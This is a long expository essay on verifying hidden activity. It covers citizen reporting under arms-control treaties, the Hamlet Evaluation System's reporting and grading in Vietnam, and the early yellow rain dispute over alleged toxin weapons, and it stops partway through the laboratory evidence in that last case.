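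Interest in citizen reporting faded during the 1960s as hopes for general disarmament receded and satellites improved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, revived the idea after the Cold War under the name societal verification. His *Societal Verification* (1993) applied it to a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He thought checks that were 90 to 95 per cent effective were generally acceptable for other weapons but not for nuclear ones, because a state that kept even a few bombs could blackmail a disarmed world. Citizens' reports would supplement the technical checks. He also wanted scientists to form watchdog organisations that would keep a register of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing.

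### The 1958 poll

The main evidence that people would take part came from an opinion poll in Melman's book. In March 1958 polling organisations interviewed 3,629 people in six countries for the sociologist William Evan. They asked whether respondents favoured a worldwide body that would make regular inspections to ensure that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles, and whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third question was whether respondents would themselves report "someone" in their country they knew was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

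| Country | People interviewed | Favoured the inspection body | Favoured a duty to report | Would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan expected support to fall from the first question to the third, as the conflict with loyalty to country grew, but in the United States it rose. At least a tenth of the Americans said they would report to an organisation they did not favour creating. Their spontaneous comments were mostly about obeying the law, which suggests that many were picturing an ordinary criminal rather than their own government. In the law journal article *Arms Control Procedure*, Portnoy (1971) similarly criticised the word "someone", because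 nobody knows how many people took it to include officials.

The interviewers also asked people about a situation that hardly any of them had faced, and they risked nothing by saying yes. Evan acknowledged that people probably held such new opinions weakly, and weakly held opinions predict conduct poorly. But he argued that people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report in every country, and that a law tends to increase support for what it requires. Melman thought the support would be massive even if only half of those who said yes acted on it. But most of the public would never see a secret weapons plant, so reporting would depend on the willingness of the plant's own staff, whom a government can select for loyalty and watch closely.

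Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But there were only 51 scientists and engineers across all six countries, and the national figures ranged from 50 to 83 per cent, so part of the difference may come from where they lived.

Later writers overstated the poll's strength. Portnoy wrote that a large majority in each country was willing to participate, but in Britain exactly half were. Rotblat stated that the samples matched the populations by age and sex and that men and women answered alike. But Evan had warned that the Indian sample contained far too few women and that 43 per cent of the Japanese sample were college graduates. In India, 69 per cent of men but 44 per cent of women said they would report a violation.

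### Portnoy's four conditions in a closed state

Portnoy's article is still useful mainly for its four conditions. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure way to do it, they must learn of violations and recognise them, and the authority must be able to tell whether a report is true. He wrote with the Soviet Union in mind, and each condition is harder to meet in a state like that.

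Melman himself doubted that the Soviet Union would meet the first. He thought citizens' reports would help little where people could not safely criticise the government, although an international inspectorate might gradually make them bolder. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet scientists were less willing than Western ones to report violations, and noted the argument that an autocratic system might produce more informants because more people resented it. He also cited a September 1960 exchange in which a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would accept whole populations as inspectors. Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time, but an answer at a question-and-answer session committed him to very little. None of this shows whether a Soviet engineer would have reported a violation.

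Other writers had suggested public telephones, walk-in offices that granted asylum, and even a radio transmitter in every household as secure channels for reports. Portnoy preferred Melman's simpler idea of using the post. Inspectors would keep mailing test letters to the inspectorate from all over the country, and missing or damaged letters would reveal interference. Melman suggested choosing inks, papers and adhesives that would show tampering. These measures might stop a government from blocking the mail, but they would do less to protect the sender. Police could let every letter through promptly and still note who posted it, or identify the sender from details that only a few workers knew.

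The third condition depends on what the treaty bans. Portnoy cited an estimate that even the relatively simple V-2 contained more than 80,000 parts, so a large missile programme would involve many potential witnesses. But a machinist who makes one part may not know what it is for. Melman noted that even American firms often kept the purpose of a project from the people working on it, and Soviet secrecy went much further. Both writers wanted the inspectorate to publish a list of telltale signs, such as unusually fine tolerances for gyroscopes. The list would help honest workers, but evaders would learn from it what to disguise, and other people would use it to report innocent factories.

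Small hidden stocks are even harder to detect. Portnoy imagined a few scientists and politicians assembling three or four bombs small enough to fit in suitcases. One of the teams that Melman recruited to devise ways of cheating thought it best to hide weapons before inspection began, and Melman agreed. He wrote that as few as six people might be able to operate some deadly systems. Rotblat, however, expected even a hidden arsenal to need many specialists. If Melman was right, citizens' reports would be more useful against new production than against the few retained bombs that worried Rotblat most.

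### Checking reports without exposing the reporter

Portnoy thought earlier advocates had noticed the danger of false reports without solving it. Honest mistakes could overwhelm an inspectorate, and a government that planned to cheat could flood it with false reports. Ambiguous reports might also cause repeated international crises.

His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 per cent without asking the accused government for comment, and only about 18 reached the next stage. For arms control, he proposed giving reports about one country to a rival power, which would compare them with satellite photographs and other intelligence. If doubts remained, the accused government would answer them and, where necessary, admit inspectors, with sanctions as the last step.

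The European figures show that a small staff can discard many weak complaints, but not that it can find hidden weapons. People who complain of mistreatment by a government can describe their own experience and supply documents, but someone who reports a hidden workshop may have only glimpsed it, and the accused state controls most of the other evidence. Sending the report to a rival could also expose legitimate military secrets or the informant, and Portnoy accepted that a rival might demand an inspection to spy. He therefore advised using citizens' reports only as a supplement to other methods at first.

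He suggested starting with a ban on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and neither superpower was likely to let inspectors look closely enough to count them, but the people who maintained the missiles could know how many there were. Monitoring of missile tests would remain the main safeguard, so a false report would do less damage.

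Rotblat proposed to deal with hoaxes by ignoring anonymous reports, investigating the reporter's good faith before acting, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He was unsure about rewards beyond expenses, which he thought might help in some cases but might also encourage false reports. His rules against hoaxes would make reports easier to assess, but they would require people to identify themselves, and people in closed states have the strongest reason not to. An inspectorate could keep names secret, but its staff might leak them or the state might work them out. It could instead accept anonymous tips and follow up only those that gave a place, a photograph or a sample to check independently, but it would then discard many true reports from people who could offer only their own account.

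### Mordechai Vanunu and Vil Mirzayanov

Two insiders who spoke out without any such system show what one person can reveal. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He smuggled in a camera and photographed models of weapon parts and an underground plant that separated plutonium, which can form the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. In 1986 he took the pictures and his account to the *Sunday Times* in London.

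The *Sunday Times* had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it was cautious. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, questioned Vanunu at length, and Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, examined his evidence. Meanwhile, a rival paper, the *Sunday Mirror*, suggested that the story was a hoax. The *Sunday Times* published on 5 October 1986 and reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, a figure calculated from the plutonium output Vanunu described. Many later estimates are lower, around 90. Vanunu was a good witness to what the plant contained, but the size of the arsenal also depended on how steadily the plant had run and how much plutonium went into each weapon.

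Vanunu came forward roughly two decades after Israel probably built its first weapons, and American intelligence had already concluded in the 1970s that Israel had them. He added evidence of the programme's scale and methods. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an inspectorate had no treaty breach to investigate.

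Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His department checked whether foreign spies could detect traces escaping from the institute's work, so he knew what the institute was trying to hide. In October 1991, and more prominently in September 1992 with the chemist Lev Fedorov, he told Russian newspapers that the institute had developed a new group of extremely poisonous nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Work on them had begun in the early 1970s, so his disclosure came about 20 years late, when Soviet controls were already collapsing.

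The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and tried him in secret for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. He later moved to the United States. His prosecution suggested that he had revealed something real, and other Soviet chemists supported parts of his account, but no international inspector checked it at the time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, banned all chemical weapons but left these agents off its list of the most closely controlled chemicals.

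In 2008 Mirzayanov published chemical structures for Novichok agents in his memoirs. Much stronger confirmation of his account came in 2018, after attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok agent, and laboratories working for the convention's inspectorate confirmed the chemical's identity. The analysis could not by itself establish who carried out the attack, and Russia denies responsibility. The convention's member states added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals in 2019.

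The two men's cases support Melman's claim that one defector can expose a large programme, but each programme employed many people for many years before one of them gave the public a detailed account. A treaty inspectorate would need the report before the weapons were ready. Neither man had a protected way to report, so a legal channel might have led them or others to come forward sooner. The two cases don't show how much sooner, or in how many other programmes no one came forward.

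### Loyalty, reprisals and informers

Rotblat considered disloyalty one of the hardest problems for citizen reporting. He noted that groups from schoolchildren to trade unions punish members who tell outsiders about wrongdoing, and that nations do so through criminal law. But he argued that people had extended their loyalty from family and town to nation as larger groups offered more security, and that nuclear weapons now gave them reason to extend it to mankind. A treaty duty to report would also remove the charge of treason.

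Melman's historical examples show how difficult citizen reporting could be. In Germany after the First World War and in British-ruled Palestine, the people making arms in secret had strong public support. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky over an article exposing secret military aviation, even though the Treaty of Versailles, which was part of German law, banned it. Portnoy thought agreements that all sides had freely negotiated would fare better, and that a government which promoted such a treaty to its people would undermine the public support it needed to cheat.

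He also addressed reprisals, arguing that evidence of a government suppressing informants would itself suggest a violation, and that the authority could make spot checks. That might deter open arrests, but an employer can dismiss an informant for another stated reason, and neighbours can shun him without breaking any law. The authority also could not protect anyone arrested before their report arrived. Portnoy doubted that rewards or a right to emigrate would help much against a hostile government, and Vanunu's kidnapping shows that leaving the country may not keep an informant safe.

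A duty to report can also create a society of informers. Bohn's proposal would have made silence a crime, giving resentful colleagues a reason to denounce one another and governments a new charge to use against critics. Portnoy counted Soviet comrades' courts and volunteer police as a helpful tradition, though these bodies also helped the state control its citizens. Rotblat argued that his register would not require scientists to spy on colleagues, because it would record changes of workplace and publication, but a state could still use it to identify dissenters. A treaty could avoid some of this danger by protecting people who report without punishing those who stay silent. That would weaken Rotblat's answer on loyalty, because people who reported could no longer say that the law had left them no choice.

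### Social media and the retreat from whistleblowing

The idea returned to official discussion after 2010. In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, suggested that a government might invite its citizens to use their phones to help prove that it had no missiles hidden in the woods, and that motion sensors in many tablets might together detect an underground nuclear test. She cited a 2009 contest in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used social networks to find ten red balloons across the United States in under nine hours. The organisers had put the balloons in plain sight and told everyone how many there were, which a state hiding missiles would not do. Gottemoeller acknowledged that governments might fake results and that some citizens would not be free to take part.

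She was among the officials who advised on *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a report by an expert group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, had convened. The group kept Rotblat's term but used it to mean that governments and international bodies would draw on information that people and expert communities had already published, such as satellite images, photographs and social media posts, and would sometimes ask them for more. The group rejected a system that relied on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". It objected that inspection by the people depended almost entirely on whistleblowing and overlooked that governments make the final judgement on compliance. It also noted that it is not always possible to check a source and keep it anonymous.

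Bryan Lee, a member of the group, gave practical reasons for caution in *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* (WMD Junction). States control the gateways to the internet, and researchers had identified people from data that companies had supposedly anonymised. Online material also contains lies and mistakes. He preferred help from selected experts to help from the general public. Volunteers searching satellite images had guided rescuers to within 1,000 feet of two dead climbers in the Andes, but nobody was trying to mislead the volunteers.

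The new definition is safer for ordinary people, but it gives up much of what Melman and Rotblat wanted. A technician may know what is inside a building when a satellite can photograph only the roof. Vanunu's most useful evidence came from below ground, and Mirzayanov's was about chemicals that no outside photograph could have identified.

Opinion outside the West was also less favourable than the early polls had suggested. In the debate *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, writing from India, warned that participants there and elsewhere could look unpatriotic and face official retaliation even if they broke no law, and that many people in developing countries saw arms control as a tool of Western domination. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, writing from Malaysia, thought engineers might take part for professional reasons, because strict export laws could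 punish their firms for supplying a weapons programme. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, writing from Egypt, noted that Facebook users there had reported a theft of radioactive material hours before state media did. None offered survey evidence, but they described pressures that the 1958 questions had not covered.

### The 2017 treaty and the limits of transparency

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was the best opportunity to put Rotblat's proposal into law. Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser proposed a "Rotblat clause" to provide for societal verification and protect those who took part. The negotiators did not agree to it, but they also left many other details of verification until later, so the omission does not prove that they rejected the principle. Still, the clause failed to win agreement among governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states,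 none of which took part in the talks, would probably resist it more.

Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at Princeton University, has since questioned whether more transparency brings more security. With Glaser and Mian, she wrote that most independent analysts of nuclear sites work in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to examine countries their own governments already distrust. The analysts buy satellite images, publish their suspicions, and prompt calls for an investigation, which can raise new questions about the same country. Secrecy comes to look like proof of guilt, while similar activity elsewhere gets less attention. Al-Sayed and colleagues add that disclosure may encourage proliferation and arms races, and that pressure from powerful countries to be more open may reduce trust among weaker ones.

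Their report came out of a workshop and does not measure how often this happens. When attention is biased, a count of suspicious sites partly reflects where people looked, though the bias does not make any particular finding false. In Rotblat's scheme, citizens would mainly have watched their own governments under rules those governments had accepted, which would reduce this bias if every country took part.

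Portnoy argued in 1971 that nuclear powers no longer needed so much secrecy, because their submarines could survive an attack and because deterrence required each side to know something of the other's strength. This makes sense for two superpowers with hundreds of missiles at sea, but if a state has only a few missiles on land, an accurate report of where they are may show an enemy what to bomb.

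## The Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam

No treaty inspectorate ever tested Melman's or Portnoy's ideas, but the United States ran a reporting network across South Vietnam during the Vietnam War, and most of its records survive. From January 1967 to January 1974, the Hamlet Evaluation System tried to measure how much control the government and the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, each had over every hamlet in the country. Viet Cong organisers often lived among the villagers, hid their membership by day, and collected taxes at night, so nobody could measure their influence by counting soldiers. According to the US National Archives' documentation for the data, *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* (NARA, 2023), the Secretary of Defense asked for the system because of shortcomings in earlier joint American and South Vietnamese reports.

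### From eighteen grades to one letter

The reports came from American district advisers, usually army officers who worked beside the South Vietnamese official governing the district. About 220 districts had an adviser. The 1967 data cover roughly 12,400 hamlets a month, so each adviser reported on 50 to 60 on average, though some had fewer than 40 and others more than 80.

Each month the American district adviser graded the hamlets in his district from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as the strength of the local guerrilla unit, Viet Cong political activity and the hamlet's own defences. The other nine concerned development, such as schools, clinics, public works and the performance of local government. He marked a hamlet "VC" instead of grading it if the Viet Cong controlled it. Staff at the province reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where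 a computer combined the grades into a single letter for each hamlet. Pentagon analysts used the results in reports to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the President.

The computer counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and averaged the 18 scores. An average of 4.50 or more made an A, 3.50 to 4.49 a B, 2.50 to 3.49 a C, 1.50 to 2.49 a D, and anything lower an E. The official guide gave the example of a hamlet with good security and poor development:

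| Indicators | Grades | Points | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on security | 3 A, 4 B, 2 C | 37 | 4.11 | B |
| Nine on development | 2 C, 4 D, 3 E | 17 | 1.89 | D |
| All 18 | 3 A, 4 B, 4 C, 4 D, 3 E | 54 | 3.00 | C |

The most important fact about this hamlet is that it was well defended but the government did little for its people, and the final C does not show this. If the two sets of grades were swapped, a hamlet with good schools and active guerrillas would also average 3.00 and receive a C. Schools probably seldom did well where guerrillas were strong, so complete reversals must have been uncommon, but small differences mattered near the boundaries between grades. Headquarters described A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure and D and E hamlets as contested, and a hamlet needed 45 points for a C. If one with 44 gained a point because more children enrolled in school,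 all its inhabitants would count as relatively secure without any change in the fighting.

Saigon also calculated separate scores for security and development, so officials could consult these as well as the combined letter grade. They also needed to know that the standard for "relatively secure" was low, since the official description of a C hamlet allowed for sniping and mines on the roads leading to it.

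### What an adviser could see

In 1967 the army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company in Massachusetts, to find out how far it could trust the advisers' grades. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported on interviews with the advisory teams in 40 districts. It found that the advisers were partly observers and partly liaison staff, because much of what they reported came from other people.

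Of 39 advisers, 16 visited at least 80 per cent of their hamlets and 13 visited fewer than 60 per cent. Advisers visited least in the districts they considered insecure, where a visit would have told them most. In those districts, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with 3 of 14 in the safest districts. Only one of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets visited at least 80 per cent of them.

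The advisers depended on the Vietnamese for the rest. Of the 40 advisers, 30 named the district chief as a source and 18 named village or hamlet chiefs. In 70 per cent of the districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own knowledge were Vietnamese. These officials knew the area far better than any American did, but many were describing the results of their own work. Only 18 advisers had any language training, so the others needed an interpreter even to question a farmer.

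American officers normally spent a year in Vietnam, and 18 of the 40 advisers had been in their district for three months or less. Half of these newcomers had poor written records to work from. In their first month, half of the 40 changed some of their predecessor's grades. Someone reading the files in Saigon could not tell whether the hamlet had changed or only the adviser's opinion of it. Pool and colleagues suggested that advisers put an asterisk next to a grade they had changed only because they now saw the hamlet differently.

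The form caused errors of its own. Of the 40 advisers, 28 said they had difficulty matching what happened in a hamlet to the grade descriptions. One indicator depended on how long Viet Cong forces outside the hamlet would take to reach it, but advisers did not know whether to assume that they would walk or come by motorised sampan. Another covered medical care, but the short worksheet mentioned only visits by medical teams, so some advisers gave an E to hamlets a few kilometres from a good government clinic, although the full instructions allowed a higher grade. Advisers could also rate their confidence in each group of three indicators, but more than two-thirds of the 40 thought these ratings had little or no value.

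### Comparing the grades with the hamlets

To test the grades, the company sent Saigon University students into 106 hamlets in 28 of the districts. The students questioned 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials about the topics on the form that such people could be expected to know. They told no one that they were working with the Americans who were interviewing the advisers. Analysts converted the answers into grades. They also produced a third set of grades, using their judgement to choose between the residents' and chiefs' answers.

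Pool and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each set and the advisers' grades. A value of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Compared with the advisers' grades | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
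| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The team concluded that the system was "basically sound as a reporting device" for the country and for districts, and reasonably reliable on security trends, but not reliable enough to judge single indicators in a single hamlet. Part of this verdict rested on a generous test, which counted how often the advisers' overall grades came within one letter of the residents'. They did so in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, but because most hamlets were graded B or C, two people grading without knowledge of the place would have come that close 66.8 per cent of the time.

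The agreement with hamlet chiefs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly half the advisers used such chiefs as a source. Where an adviser had copied a chief's opinion and the students then asked the same chief, the study compared the chief's opinion with itself. This circular reporting made the system look more accurate than it was.

Other features of the study made the system look worse than it was. The answers a handful of villagers give a stranger in a war zone are a poor standard of truth, as the study acknowledged. The students also could not enter E hamlets or those under Viet Cong control. Advisers who could easily tell a Viet Cong base from a quiet market town might still disagree with others about which hamlets were Bs and which were Cs. The correlations therefore probably understate how well the grades separated the best hamlets from the worst.

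The results for individual indicators are more useful than the overall figures. Advisers agreed most with the other sources about things that people could count or would remember. For Viet Cong military incidents, the correlation was 0.38 with residents, 0.51 with chiefs and 0.54 with the analysts. Agreement on education was also fairly good, probably because advisers could count classrooms and pupils. Advisers did not agree with any of the other sources about misconduct by friendly troops. They were poorly placed to hear such complaints because their informants were often officials on the same side as the troops.

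Training also seemed to help. The adviser's average for the district was within one letter of the analysts' in 14 of the 16 districts where he had studied Vietnamese, but in only 6 of the other 12. It was within one letter in all 9 districts that had a civilian adviser, compared with 11 of the 19 without one. These groups are small, and better officers may have gone to particular districts. Longer experience was associated with less agreement. Advisers in their first three months agreed with the analysts in 10 of 11 districts, while those with more than seven months agreed in only 8 of 13, usually because they gave higher grades. The study could not establish whether they had learned things that the analysts missed or had come to believe in their own programme.

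### Pressure for progress and the Tet offensive

An adviser's superiors at the province reviewed his hamlet grades and also wrote the report on which his promotion depended. The advisers nevertheless told Pool and colleagues that they reported honestly, though one of the 40 said he took account of how his superior would receive his grades. Two had felt pressure from a Vietnamese district chief and said they had resisted it. Province staff denied judging officers by the grades.

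Officers had good reason to give these answers whether or not they were true, even when promised anonymity. The grades give a less certain picture. Net changes in the sampled provinces were usually small, but more were upward than downward. Some hamlets may have improved in 1967, and a mid-year change to the form also moved grades. The study acknowledged that declines might be going unreported. It also warned that if commanders paid more attention to the system, advisers might take this as a request to show progress.

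The advisers were more optimistic than the people they were compared with. Their overall grade was more than one letter above the analysts' in 31 of the 106 hamlets and more than one letter below it in 2. On security alone they were no more optimistic than the others, so the gap came from development. Pool and colleagues argued that a constant bias would not distort trends. That is true, but if advisers become more optimistic because headquarters wants better figures, the ratings will rise even if the countryside has not improved. Combining ratings from thousands of hamlets does not remove this bias, because it cancels random errors but not errors that most advisers share.

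By late 1967 headquarters wanted better figures. President Johnson's administration was trying to persuade the American public that the war was going well, and it could quote the system's percentage. Around the turn of the year, the official count showed about two-thirds of the population living in relatively secure places. At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns. The secure share fell to about 60 per cent in the next count.

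The earlier total was not a forecast, and the form had no question about whether the enemy was preparing to attack the cities. An adviser could correctly report that his hamlets were quiet while enemy troops gathered elsewhere or passed through at night. Officials cited the percentage as evidence that the enemy was weakening, but the advisers had not been asked to assess that. The drop after Tet is also hard to interpret, because government troops had left many hamlets to defend the towns. Their departure made the countryside less secure, but it also made it harder for advisers to visit the hamlets and check.

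The totals later recovered and kept rising. By 1970 American officials believed that 93 per cent of the rural population lived in relatively secure places. South Vietnam fell in 1975, mainly to a conventional invasion by the North Vietnamese army. The 1970 figure may have been right about guerrillas, but it was little help in judging whether the state would survive.

### Asking for facts and grading them in Saigon

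The Pentagon redesigned the system because advisers applied different standards. The new version ran alongside the old one for several months and fully replaced it in 1970. According to NARA, it was designed so that advisers supplied facts and a computer program applied the same expert criteria everywhere.

Advisers now answered multiple-choice questions about each hamlet and village, some every month and others every quarter. One question was whether armed enemy forces had been in the inhabited parts of the hamlet that month, and the options were no, once, sporadically or regularly. Another was whether people the Viet Cong particularly wanted to kill, such as local officials and militia members, slept at home. If some of them went somewhere safer at night, the adviser had to estimate how many. This was a clever question because the villagers at risk had probably judged the danger more carefully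 than a visiting officer could.

The form also recorded where the information came from. The adviser had to report whether he or his colleagues had visited the hamlet, and whether his sources were mainly at district, village or hamlet level. He also noted whether the district chief agreed with his answers and, if they strongly disagreed, which of them was more optimistic. This let staff see some of the doubts and disagreements that the old form had hidden.

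In Saigon the program combined the answers in stages. It first graded 19 subjects, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement and public health. It combined these grades into six broader ones, then into three for security, politics, and social and economic conditions, and finally into one letter. The designers had asked experts how much different answers should count, and used Bayes' theorem to turn their judgements into scores. Staff in Saigon did not give the advisers the scoring rules, so an officer who wanted his hamlet to get a B could no longer work out exactly which answers would produce that grade.

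The revision made grading much more consistent. Two advisers who gave the same answers now produced the same letter grade, and a new officer with stricter standards distorted the trend less. The revision did much less to improve advisers' access to information. An adviser who had relied on the district chief for grades could still rely on him for the facts behind the answers. The adviser could also guess that "once" would look better than "regularly", even without knowing the weights. If he had no evidence of a secret Viet Cong organisation, he could choose "no known or suspected infrastructure", so a hamlet where nobody dared to talk might look the same as one with no such organisation.

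Some of the answers meant to be factual were still opinions. Advisers had to say whether the local militia had performed poorly, satisfactorily or outstandingly, and whether its main weakness was equipment, training or a lack of aggressiveness. The expert weights were also judgements, but the same weights now applied to everyone's answers. In January 1971 the Pentagon gave more weight to political factors such as terrorism and the secret Viet Cong organisation, so a hamlet's letter grade could change even if its answers did not. Quarterly answers also stayed in the file for the months in between, which could make a hamlet look more stable than it was. When the American advisers left, Vietnamese officials took over the reporting until the data ended in 1974.

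### What later researchers found in the answers

The stored answers have proved more useful than the national percentages. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them to test Kalyvas's earlier theory about killing in civil wars. The theory holds that an armed group needs local informers to identify its enemies, and that people inform only where the group is strong enough to protect them. Where its control is complete, it has few enemies left to kill. Targeted killing should therefore be most common where a group is dominant but not fully in control. Kalyvas and Kocher found roughly this pattern in Viet Cong assassinations and kidnappings.

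This pattern would be unlikely to appear if the advisers had invented their answers or copied them forward without thought, since none of them knew the theory. But the same adviser usually answered the questions about control and about violence. If he heard of a kidnapping and decided that the Viet Cong must be strong there, he would create some of the relationship himself. The finding is good evidence that the answers contained information, but weaker evidence that any one answer was accurate.

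In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used the scoring program's rounding to estimate the effects of American bombing. The revised program calculated a continuous security score from 1 to 5 and rounded it to a whole number, which became a letter grade. Military planners saw only the letter. A hamlet scoring 2.49 became a D and one scoring 2.51 became a C, although the answers behind the two scores were almost the same. American forces bombed the lower-graded hamlets more heavily. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just either side of the cut-offs. Since nobody in the field could aim for one side of a threshold, later differences between these hamlets were probably due to the bombing.

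They found that bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, whose military and political activity increased in the bombed hamlets. Local government there grew weaker, and people took less part in civic organisations. The estimate strictly applies only to hamlets near a cut-off, and a village that was already a Viet Cong base might have responded differently. Random mistakes by advisers would tend to obscure such an effect and would be unlikely to create it.

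These studies support the claim that the reports held real information, especially when they recorded events. They don't show that the national totals were reliable. Those totals combined measures of schooling with measures of guerrilla activity, reflected any optimism the advisers shared, and went to people who wanted to know who was winning. Rounding led to heavier bombing of one of two nearly identical hamlets, but the greater mistake was to expect bombing to weaken the Viet Cong in either, and better reporting would not have solved that problem.

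## Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak as disputes over cause

In two disputes that began in the late 1970s, outsiders accepted that people had fallen ill and died but disagreed about why. Hmong villagers from Laos described poison falling from aircraft. The United States blamed a Soviet toxin weapon, while critics blamed disease and ordinary bombs and argued that the supposed poison was bee droppings. In the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, at least 66 people died of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the American government blamed a leak from a military laboratory.

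The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigated both cases. He was the leading critic of the American charge about yellow rain, so the accounts he helped write come from one side of that argument.

### Reports from Laos and Cambodia

The Hmong are a highland people of Laos and neighbouring countries. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited a Hmong army to fight the Lao communists and the North Vietnamese. Part of it kept fighting after the communist victory in 1975, and Lao and Vietnamese forces attacked its villages with aircraft and artillery. Tens of thousands of Hmong fled across the Mekong to camps in Thailand.

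Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, summarises what the refugees told American officials. They said aircraft had dropped bombs, fired rockets or released a spray. About 70 per cent of the reports described an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain on roofs and left sticky spots. Others mentioned red, green, white or blue smoke. People said they had vomited, sometimes with blood, that their skin had blistered, and that animals and crops had died. By the end of 1981 the reports covered 260 incidents in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths.

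Forces resisting the Vietnamese in Cambodia reported another 124 attacks and 981 deaths. Most of these reports came from the Khmer Rouge, whose murderous government Vietnam had overthrown, and Western analysts at first suspected propaganda.

No Western observer saw any of the attacks. In September 1978, when the American embassy in Bangkok first passed on Hmong accounts of deaths, it told Washington to treat them as "raw information rather than confirmed fact", as Meselson and Robinson (2008) note in *The Yellow Rain Affair*.

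### The 1981 charge

The symptoms did not match any known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US Army medical intelligence, suggested that the cause was trichothecenes, a family of poisons that moulds produce on grain. They burn the skin and cause vomiting and internal bleeding. Soviet scientists had studied them closely after bread made from mouldy grain killed thousands of people in 1944. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and reported finding three trichothecenes.

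On 13 September Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poison to its allies. If he was right, the Soviet Union had violated treaties banning the use and possession of such weapons.

Haig's only physical evidence was the one plant sample. In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified documents to trace its history. Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill in the area it came from, some after drinking the water, but their officials had seen no spraying and no chemical shells. The embassy's regional medical officer examined patients and attributed their illness to malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish before anyone had confirmed the result. Richard Burt,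 a senior State Department official, urged Haig to move quickly so that the administration would look well informed.

Haig and his successor, George Shultz, sent Congress fuller reports in 1982, which listed about 400 attacks.

### Laboratory results that others could not repeat

The Minnesota laboratory and another at Rutgers University reported traces of trichothecenes in six environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from 20 people. Government laboratories then tried to confirm these findings. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. British scientists at Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples from people, and French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either.

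The sharpest disagreement was over a yellow powder from Laos. The Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2 in it. The American and British government laboratories found none in their portions of the same powder, although they could have detected a few parts per million.

Meselson and Robinson suspected contamination. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of trichothecenes for years, and a trace left on glassware could produce a false positive. A 1987 report from army medical intelligence supported their doubts. It showed that the laboratory had found trichothecenes in the blood or urine of 24 of the 146 controls (16 per cent), who had not reported an attack. The report concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence of weapons.

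The laboratory had reported a higher rate among alleged victims, nearly 40 per cent of about 80 samples. The difference is weak evidence for the charge, because most of these people had given blood weeks after the alleged attacks. In army experiments on monkeys, the breakdown product of T-2 disappeared from the blood so fast that it was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Contamination, or a recent meal of mouldy grain, would explain a positive result better than a spray several weeks earlier.

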